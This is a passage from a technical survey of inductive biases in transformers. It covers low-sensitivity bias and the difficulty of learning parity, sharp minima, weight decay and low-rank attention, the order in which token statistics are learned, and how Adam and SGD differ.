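Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, first looked for this preference in untrained networks with random weights. They estimated the average sensitivity of the functions these networks computed, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they drew every parameter uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity, much lower than LSTMs. With Xavier initialization, a standard scheme that produces far smaller weights, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

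They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels, until the networks fit every label. There are about $10^{12}$ strings of this length, so a trained network's sensitivity depends almost entirely on how it labels strings outside the training set. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers ended with much lower values. On two sets of film reviews, sensitivity also rose during training, but the transformers did not consistently end lower than the LSTMs.

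### Sparse functions and wrong labels

A *sparse* function depends on only a few of the input bits, so its average sensitivity is low however long the string is. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers do well on such functions and LSTMs often do not, but that LSTMs do better than transformers on full parity.

| Function | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggled to fit the training data | Generalized well |
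| Parity of 4 bits among 40 | Generalized well | 100% on training strings, about 50% on new ones |
| Majority of 5 bits among 50 to 200, with 10–30% wrong labels | Near-perfect | Below 75% on the longer strings |
| One bit among 100 to 700, with 10–30% wrong labels | Near-perfect | Below 75% on the longer strings |

Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits among 40 when 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong. They reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels (90 per cent with 10 per cent noise, for example) because they did not fit the wrong ones. Some runs began to fit the wrong labels much later.

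Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain these successes. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 bits among 40, and each choice gives a parity function with the same sensitivity, so the bias does not favor the correct one. Transformers failed to generalize on the parity of 5 bits among 100, which is only slightly more sensitive but has about 75 million possible choices of bits. With strings of varying length, the two architectures performed similarly.

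### The influence of one symbol on a long input

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) derives the bias from the architecture. It starts from Hahn's earlier result that, without layer normalization, changing one of $n$ symbols changes the output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, because each symbol gets only a small share of the attention.

Taken alone, this bound proves too much. It implies that transformers should struggle even to report the first bit of a long string, which they learn easily. Layer normalization provides a way around it. For a vector with variance $\sigma^2$, it multiplies deviations from the mean by

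$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries of the vector are almost equal, this factor is large. Suppose that a changed bit among 10,000 shifts the entries by about 0.0001. If their standard deviation is also about 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is zero, normalization multiplies the shift by 10,000 and makes it large enough to reverse the answer. With PyTorch's default $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, a single normalization can multiply by at most 316, so the network would need several in a row or larger weights.

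Hahn and Rofin multiply the largest such factors of all the layers to get a total amplification $B(x)$ for each input. (They add 1 to each factor for technical reasons.) For a transformer with $H$ heads per layer that computes $f$, they prove that

$$C\cdot \mathbb E\big[B(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\ln n}}-\frac Hn,$$

where $\mathrm{as}_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity at length $n$ and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the first term on the right is $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, which is 4.7 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000. Either the weights or the amplification must therefore grow with the length. For majority and the first bit, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero.

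The inequality describes how the requirement grows, but it is too loose to rule out parity for a particular model, because $C$ contains an exponential of the query-key norms in all layers after the first. If token vectors have 64 entries and a single later layer has a query-key norm of only 0.1, which allows scores of up to 6.4, the exponential exceeds $10^{11}$.

### Sharp minima

Strong amplification requires the entries of a vector to be almost exactly equal, and a small change to the parameters makes them less equal. In the example with 10,000 bits, a random parameter change that shifts the entries by about 0.01 raises their standard deviation to about 0.01. The amplification factor falls from 10,000 to about 100, so changing a bit now moves the output by 0.01 instead of 1. When token vectors have many entries, almost every random parameter change has this effect.

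Hahn and Rofin measure the damage by the average squared change in the network's output $T_\theta$ when a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ shifts its parameters:

$$S_{\rho,n}=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

A network that fits the data but has a large $S_{\rho,n}$ sits in a *sharp minimum*, where the loss rises steeply in most directions. If the outputs are 1 and −1 and the token vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as there are layers, then

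$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}S_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n}-\text{(a term that shrinks exponentially with width)}.$$

For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. A nudge of any size ruins the network's answers on long enough inputs.

This theorem applies to ordinary softmax attention at any numerical precision, unlike Hahn's earlier proof for hard attention, and it doesn't assume that attention is saturated. It covers encoders that output a single value, and it describes the solutions rather than how training reaches them.

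However, low sensitivity doesn't guarantee a flat minimum. The simplest transformer for majority compares the share of 1s with 0.5. Suppose a small change to the weights moves this threshold to 0.501. With 30 bits, no answer changes, because no multiple of 1/30 lies between 0.5 and 0.501. With a million bits, the share falls between them in about 48 per cent of all strings, and the network gets these wrong. The theorem gives no lower bound for majority, but a transformer that computes it can also be fragile on very long inputs.

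On short inputs, the two functions differ as Hahn and Rofin expected. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten initializations per length. The sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not fit the function, so these results don't show how often training finds a solution.

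In 39 successful runs on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Weight decay then reduced the parameter norm while the amplification grew exponentially, which is the trade-off that the inequality requires.

Other work also connects complex functions with sharp minima. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that products of many bits need both larger weights and a feedforward layer whose output oscillates more, which increases the curvature of the loss. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that simpler functions tend to have flatter minima in plain feedforward networks. The link between complexity and sharpness is therefore not specific to transformers, although Hahn and Rofin's argument about input length depends on attention.

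### Parity can be expressed but is hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak's two-layer construction showed that softmax transformers can compute parity, but its position vectors depend on the length of the input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer construction without this dependence. It uses softmax, works with or without causal masking and needs no layer normalization. It doesn't contradict the $1/n$ bound, because the bound assumes vectors of limited size and the construction's position vectors grow with position. The construction also only has to give the correct answer the highest probability, by however small a margin.

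They also prove that one layer is never enough to compute parity. For a fixed final symbol, each entry of a head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the other bits. The layer therefore computes its answer from a fixed number of linear functions, using the same formula at every length. Functions of this form have an average sensitivity of at most $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$, while parity's is $n$. The proof allows weights of any size, so sharper attention doesn't remove the limit.

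Deeper transformers have enough capacity to compute parity, yet training seldom finds the solution on longer strings. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, transformers learned parity on up to 20 bits but struggled at 40. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, report that transformers fail to fit even their training data on parity, and attribute this to an obstacle in optimization. A sharp minimum can explain why an update steps over a nearby solution, but not by itself why the loss shows no early progress towards it.

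Intermediate steps make computing parity much easier. If the model writes the parity of the first $i$ bits at step $i$, each answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so each step has sensitivity 2. Hahn and Rofin trained an encoder-decoder transformer this way and found low sharpness even at lengths around 300.

### How much of parameter space is available

Fragile solutions should also take up little space among all possible parameter settings. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove a result of this kind by counting the strings at which a function has sensitivity zero. They draw the parameters uniformly from a bounded region and require a fixed minimum margin between the outputs for "yes" and "no". For a transformer with $L$ layers and token vectors of $D$ entries, the function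 then has, with probability 1, at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $N$. The proof shows that parameters with enough amplification to make a given string sensitive occupy a small volume, and that this volume shrinks fast enough as strings get longer.

Parity has no strings of sensitivity zero, so the parameter settings that compute it at all lengths have measure zero, which means a random draw has probability zero of producing one. The same is true of the function that outputs the first bit, since changing that bit always changes the output. Majority has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero, so the theorem doesn't exclude it.

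These results are about arbitrarily long inputs. At a single length, a network that separates "yes" from "no" by more than the required margin normally stays correct after a small enough change to its parameters, so its function occupies a positive volume of parameter space. For $D=512$ and $L=6$, the guaranteed number of insensitive strings exceeds the total number of strings at any length below about 310 bits, so the guarantee can only hold at longer lengths.

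The theorem also sets the constant $\varepsilon$ in layer normalization to zero, whereas real software uses a positive value. Kövér and colleagues prove that with a positive $\varepsilon$, no function that keeps depending on its input, including majority, can maintain a fixed margin as inputs grow. They conjecture that majority occupies a positive volume when $\varepsilon$ is zero, but the shifted-threshold example makes this doubtful if one set of parameters has to work at every length.

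In experiments with strings of 100 bits, randomly initialized transformers had zero or near-zero sensitivity on most strings under four initialization schemes. After training on 10,000 strings per function, every model trained on the first bit or majority learned its function perfectly, while the models trained on parity did not reach the correct sensitivities. The success on the first bit shows that an asymptotic proof of unlearnability can be irrelevant at practical lengths.

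### When the bias hides the true function

A preference for low sensitivity helps keep a few wrong labels from misleading the model, but it can hurt when the inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed labels from clean strings, then flipped each bit with probability $p$ before showing the strings to the model. They tested whether the trained model had learned the original function.

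Noise of this kind can make a simpler function the better prediction. Suppose the label is 1 only for the string 111, and $p=0.25$. When the model receives 111, the probability that the original string was also 111 is only $0.75^3=0.42$. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every string. This constant function has a sensitivity of zero, while the true function has an average sensitivity of 0.75. For random functions of $n$ bits, Peters and colleagues derive that the best predictor under noise has an average sensitivity of about $0.43n$ at $p=0.1$ and $0.30n$ at $p=0.25$, compared with $0.5n$ without noise.

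The best predictor from noisy inputs can differ from the true function, but the two are the same for parity and for majority on an odd number of bits. Transformers learned sparse versions of both, in which only a few bits are relevant. On sparse majorities, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. On 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 relevant bits, transformers made nearly optimal predictions on noisy test strings but usually failed to recover the true function.

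Any learner that minimizes error on noisy data will prefer the function that best predicts those data, so most of these failures are not evidence of a bias. To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues chose a target function with almost the same error on noisy data as a much less sensitive alternative. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded high sensitivity, transformers could learn the target function. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity.) The added term worked only for a narrow range of strengths, and it failed when the less sensitive function was clearly more accurate on the noisy data.

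### Initialization and training

Random transformers tend to have low sensitivity before any training, so this bias comes from the architecture and its initialization. It would carry over to trained models if training worked like drawing random parameters until a draw fits the data. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent behaves approximately this way in several kinds of network. Under the same assumption, functions that have measure zero before training still have measure zero afterwards.

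However, the initial sensitivity doesn't determine the final sensitivity. In the random-label experiment, transformers and LSTMs both started with low sensitivity under Xavier initialization but ended with very different sensitivities. Training on the random labels raised sensitivity in both architectures and reached less sensitive functions first. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adds that the preference for simple functions depends on design choices, especially the activation function in the feedforward layers.

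Training may also favour low sensitivity because it tends to settle in flat minima. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, labelled by a random function. The models' labels for the remaining strings made the whole function less sensitive than the true one. New transformers trained on all 1,024 labels reached flatter minima on these completed functions than on the true ones. This fits a preference for flat minima, but the same pattern would appear if low-sensitivity functions occupied a larger volume of parameter space at initialization.

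### Comparison with saturation

The claim that one symbol has little influence concerns the limit of long inputs. It is compatible with a saturated head depending entirely on a single token, because saturation concerns the limit of large weights. The same distinction applies to dispersion.

A function that depends on only one token can also have low average sensitivity. For example, a head that always selects the first token is highly sensitive to that token but ignores all the others, so its average sensitivity is 1. More generally, Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved around 1990 that the average sensitivity of functions in AC0 is at most a power of $\log n$. Hard-attention transformers compute only functions in AC0, so they all have low average sensitivity on long strings.

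The random networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues probably reach low sensitivity in two ways, depending on how their weights are initialized. With weights between −10 and 10 and token vectors of 256 entries, attention scores have a standard deviation in the thousands, so most heads select a single token. With Xavier initialization, the standard deviation is about 1, and heads average over many tokens. Low sensitivity alone is therefore not evidence for or against saturation.

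Four tasks show where the predictions differ.

| Function | Hard attention | Saturated attention | Low-sensitivity bias | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | Can express it | Can express it | Easy | Learn it |
| Majority | Cannot express it | Can express it | Easy | Learn it |
| Parity | Cannot express it | Can express it | Hard | Fail on longer strings |
| Flip-flop | Can express it | Can express it | Easy | Fail beyond the training lengths |

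The low-sensitivity and hard-attention accounts predict different results on majority, and the evidence favours low sensitivity. Altabaa and colleagues found that trained transformers even generalize to longer strings on majority. Low sensitivity also predicts the failure on parity, but saturation alone doesn't, because saturated attention can compute parity with two layers and layer normalization.

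Neither account explains the failure on the flip-flop language. The answer depends on the last symbol other than e, which in a random string of a, b and e is usually very close to the end. On average, only about two of the possible single-symbol replacements change the answer, whatever the string's length. The difficult strings, in which a long run of e's follows the decisive symbol, are too rare to affect this average much.

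Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including AC0, TC0, C-RASP and sensitivity, and found that none explains all the results. For example, C-RASP wrongly predicts that *k-hop induction* is hard. In this task, the model repeatedly finds an earlier copy of the current token and moves to the token after it. Small transformers learned the task and generalized to longer inputs. The task requires attention that selects tokens by their content, which saturation describes but average sensitivity does not measure.

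## Low-rank weights and the order in which patterns are learned

To select a token by its content, a head has to compare features of two token vectors. The rank of its query-key matrix $M=W_QW_K^\top$ limits how many independent comparisons it can make. Apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention score is

$$x_iMx_j^\top=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j),$$

where $r$ is the rank, the $u_k$ and $v_k$ are vectors of length 1, and the positive numbers $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $M$. Each term multiplies one feature of the query's token by one feature of the key's token. The rank can't exceed $d_k$, which is often 128 or less even when token vectors have thousands of entries. Small initial weights and weight decay may lower it further.

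### Rank growth from small initial weights

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues explain the effect of small initial weights in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023). They analyse a transformer whose attention matrices are all diagonal and train it by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Each diagonal entry of $M$ is then a product $uv$ of one query parameter and one key parameter. If $g$ is the rate at which raising this product lowers the loss, then

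$$\dot u=g\,v,\qquad \dot v=g\,u.$$

If both parameters start at a small positive $\alpha$ and $g$ is positive and roughly constant, both grow like $\alpha e^{gt}$ and reach size 1 at time $\ln(1/\alpha)/g$.

With $\alpha=10^{-6}$, an entry with $g=1$ reaches size 1 at time 13.8. A second entry with $g=0.5$ is then only a millionth, because it is the product of two parameters that have each grown to 0.001. The loss stays almost flat until the first entry becomes large, then drops quickly, and flattens again while the next entry grows. In the limit of small $\alpha$, each stage raises the rank of at most one query-key or value-output matrix, by at most one. If $M$ were a single trainable matrix, its entries would grow at the rates $g$ from the start, and the second would be half as large as the first.

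The proof requires the weights to settle at finite values after each stage. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that this can fail for losses with exponential tails, so the theory does not cover many settings in which weights grow without limit. It also does not cover Adam. Under sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, all the diagonal entries would grow at the same speed, so learning would not happen in separate stages.

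Rank nevertheless grew gradually when they trained ordinary vision transformers and GPT-2 with Adam, starting from weights of the usual size. They measured the change in $M$ since initialization by its *stable rank*, $\sum_k\sigma_k^2/\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. The stable rank of the change rose during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial matrix. It ended lower in vision transformers that started from smaller weights. A low-rank change doesn't make the trained matrix low-rank, though, because the random initial matrix is still part of it.

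### Weight decay as a penalty on the sum of singular values

In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding $\frac\lambda2(\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2)$ to the loss, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that this acts as a penalty on the *nuclear norm* of the product, $\|M\|_*=\sum_k\sigma_k$. With the singular value decomposition $M=USV^\top$,

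$$\|M\|_*=\mathrm{tr}(U^\top W_QW_K^\top V)\le\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|\le\tfrac12\left(\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2\right).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because $(\|W_Q\|-\|W_K\|)^2$ is never negative. Both are equalities if $W_Q=U\sqrt S$ and $W_K=V\sqrt S$. The smallest penalty for a given $M$ is therefore $\lambda\|M\|_*$.

Training moves towards this cheapest factorization whatever the loss. If $G$ is the gradient of the unpenalized loss with respect to $M$, the two matrices change at the rates $-GW_K-\lambda W_Q$ and $-G^\top W_Q-\lambda W_K$. The terms with $G$ cancel in the difference

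$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_Q^\top W_Q-W_K^\top W_K\right)=-2\lambda\left(W_Q^\top W_Q-W_K^\top W_K\right),$$

which therefore shrinks exponentially. When it reaches zero, the penalty equals $\lambda\|M\|_*$.

For example, suppose that the best query-key matrix without a penalty is

$$M_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 3 and 1 and nuclear norm 4. Choosing $W_Q=M_0$ and $W_K$ as the identity gives $\frac12(10+2)=6$. The balanced choice, with 1.37 on the diagonal and 0.37 off it in both matrices, gives 4.

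Kobayashi and colleagues show that when the loss is half the squared distance from $M$ to $M_0$ plus the penalty, each singular value $s$ of $M_0$ falls to $s-\lambda$, or to zero if $\lambda\ge s$. A penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|M\|^2$ on a single matrix would instead divide every singular value by $1+\lambda$ and leave the rank unchanged. The table uses $\lambda=1.5$ and shows the scores between a query from token $(1,0)$ and keys from tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

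| Training | Singular values | Scores of the two keys |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Penalty on a single matrix | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Penalty on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | 1.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 |

The head in the last row now gives the two keys equal scores. Scaling up its weights doesn't break the tie, because it multiplies both scores by the same constant. The saturated version of this head averages the two tokens, while the saturated versions of the other two heads select the first. Low rank is therefore one way to get the exact ties that a saturated head needs for averaging.

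### Rank in trained language models

AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the derivation covers it only approximately. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied the decay on the attention matrices. They measured *pseudo-rank*, the share of singular values needed to reach 95 per cent of their sum. Stronger decay lowered it, and the common setting of $\lambda=0.1$ gave a noticeably lower value than no decay.

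Removing weight decay from attention did not improve the models. With a decay of 0.1 on the feedforward layers, test perplexity was 11.72 with no attention decay, 11.67 with an attention decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25. These differences are about as large as the statistical errors, but an attention decay of 0.1 was best at every feedforward setting tested. Feedforward decay had a larger effect, lowering perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52 when it was raised from 0 to 0.25 with attention decay at 0.1.

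They also examined the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that the nuclear norm of each head's matrix almost equals its upper bound, $\frac12(\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2)$. Weight decay therefore penalizes the nuclear norm in this model, but the match doesn't show that the rank is low. It is also weak evidence that training balanced $W_Q$ and $W_K$, because two random matrices of the same shape, 4,096 by 128, already come within about 1 per cent of the bound.

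*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, with the OLMo-2 design and a billion parameters, and found less effect at the usual setting of $\lambda=0.1$. Stronger decay again lowered the rank, but at 0.1 the query-key matrices stayed close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved their rank and left the value-output matrices almost unchanged. OLMo 2 normalizes its queries and keys, so its attention scores depend on more than the product $W_QW_K^\top$, and the nuclear-norm identity doesn't strictly apply. Noise in AdamW's updates may also keep adding small amounts to the weights in every direction.

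Models trained with stronger weight decay often learned more from later fine-tuning. In a longer run, a decay of 1.0 raised the pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71 but improved results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest lower rank as one possible reason. Strong decay also reduced overfitting and made it easier for a linear classifier to read information from the token vectors, so rank may not be the cause.

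Whether a matrix counts as low-rank also depends on the measure. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 2, but it takes 95 of the 100 values to reach 95 per cent of their sum. A head with one dominant comparison and many weaker ones can therefore appear low-rank by the first measure and nearly full-rank by the second.

### Frequent tokens first, then pairs

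Training also favours some patterns, which the network learns earlier than others. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) introduced the term *distributional simplicity bias* for the tendency to learn simple statistics of the data, such as averages, before more complex ones. In text, the simplest statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (*unigrams*), followed by those of pairs of neighbouring tokens (*bigrams*).

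Belrose, Pope and colleagues connect the two cases in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). If $x_{i,a}$ is 1 when position $i$ holds token $a$ and 0 otherwise, the average of $x_{i,a}$ is the frequency of $a$ at position $i$, and the average of $x_{i,a}x_{i+1,b}$ is the frequency of the pair $ab$ starting there. The frequencies of longer sequences are averages of longer products.

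To find out which statistics a model uses, they generated text that matches the training data only in its unigram or bigram frequencies and is otherwise random. A model that relies on bigrams should predict the bigram text well, while one that expects longer patterns should do worse. They tested saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigrams and then for bigrams, within the first 0.2 per cent of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, as the models' predictions began to rely on structure that the artificial text lacks. A much longer learning-rate warm-up didn't consistently change this pattern.

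After that the loss fell again, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to infer what kind of text it is. In the 12-billion-parameter model, later tokens in the bigram text became easier to predict than earlier ones only after step 8,000. The loss never rose on text that matched the frequencies of three- or four-token sequences, so this test clearly separates only the first two stages.

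Two other methods support a longer series of learning stages. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) used artificial copies of natural text that keep interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order, and found that transformers learn low-order interactions first and then progressively higher orders. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' predictions for real words with the frequencies of sequences of one to five words. Across 1,418 checkpoints, the correlation peaked first for single words and then for progressively longer sequences.

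The checkpoints included Mamba and RWKV, which don't use softmax attention. When Michaelov and colleagues trained these two architectures and a transformer on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher with each other from step 80 on. Saturation therefore can't be the general cause of the order in which models learn patterns. *Position* (2026) points out that the data could be responsible, because training may favour patterns that occur often, and simple statistics may describe most of the frequent ones. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence about such effects but are rare at realistic scales because of their cost.

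Models keep the patterns they learn early, even after their predictions stop following those patterns closely. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for a small set of parameters that predicts bigrams when all the others, apart from the embeddings and normalization, are set to zero. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17 per cent of the non-embedding parameters made predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with true bigram predictions. These subnetworks worked best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model most resembled a bigram model, and they still existed at the end of training. Removing them badly damaged the full models' predictions. The search can also find weaker bigram subnetworks in untrained models, so the removal test is better evidence than the search that trained models use them.

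Most of the subnetwork's parameters are in the first feedforward layer, and only 6 per cent are in query and key matrices at the end of training. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so a model can learn it before any attention head becomes sharp. Patterns that involve earlier tokens need attention, and the plateaus that Zucchet and colleagues measured suggest that these patterns take longer to learn. The rise in sensitivity during training also fits a progression from simple to complex functions.

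### Adam and gradient descent

The optimizer can change how simple the final solution is. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate one cluster of points on the left from two vertically stacked clusters on the right. A straight boundary based on the horizontal coordinate works well, but a bent boundary that also uses the vertical coordinate is more accurate. Networks trained with gradient descent learned the straight boundary, while those trained with Adam learned the bent one.

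They prove this difference for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps and for sign descent. Gradient descent turns every neuron towards the horizontal coordinate. Sign descent takes steps of the same size in both coordinates, no matter how small the vertical gradient is, so some neurons learn to use both.

In another test, either the handwritten digit or a coloured patch in the corner was enough to identify each image's class. After Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the patch colours, a network trained with Adam classified 86 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 66.6 per cent for one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The network trained with Adam still preferred simple features. When images combined an easy digit with a harder picture of a car or truck, accuracy on the worst group, in which the digit and vehicle usually disagreed, was 14 per cent with Adam and 1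 per cent with SGD. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 85 and 71 per cent, so both networks had learned more about the vehicles than they used.

None of the proofs concern transformers, and the tests on photographs used convolutional networks. The experiments on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, are probably the only ones that used transformers, since researchers commonly fine-tune BERT on these datasets. On both, models trained with Adam had higher worst-group accuracy than those trained with SGD. Language models are normally trained with Adam or AdamW, so results about SGD may overstate how much language models ignore complex features. But Pythia was also trained with Adam and still learned unigrams and bigrams first, so Adam doesn't eliminate the tendency to learn simpler patterns first.

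### Few comparisons or decisive ones

The rank of a head's query-key matrix limits which features the head can compare, while saturation describes how strongly the resulting scores affect its attention. A rank-one matrix can still produce sharp attention if its singular value is large enough, and doubling all the weights changes the sharpness but not the rank.

Weight decay lowers both, but not equally. In the simplified model, a decay of 1 changes singular values of 12, 2 and 0.5 to 11, 1 and 0. The weakest comparison disappears and the middle one loses half its strength, but the strongest, which does most to make attention sharp, loses only 8 per cent. Weight decay can therefore remove weak comparisons and still leave a head nearly saturated, although it prevents the unlimited growth that full saturation requires.

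Attention sinks combine low rank with sharp attention. In the simplified case that Súkeník and colleagues analysed, a sink needs a rank-one matrix, while a head in which each of $n$ tokens attends to itself needs rank $n$.

As the weights grow, approximately low-rank weights behave differently from exactly low-rank ones. If the second singular value in the last row of the 2-by-2 example were 0.01 instead of zero, the two keys would score 0.755 and 0.745, and the saturated head would select the first instead of averaging them. A comparison too weak to matter in the trained model can therefore determine which token the saturated model selects.
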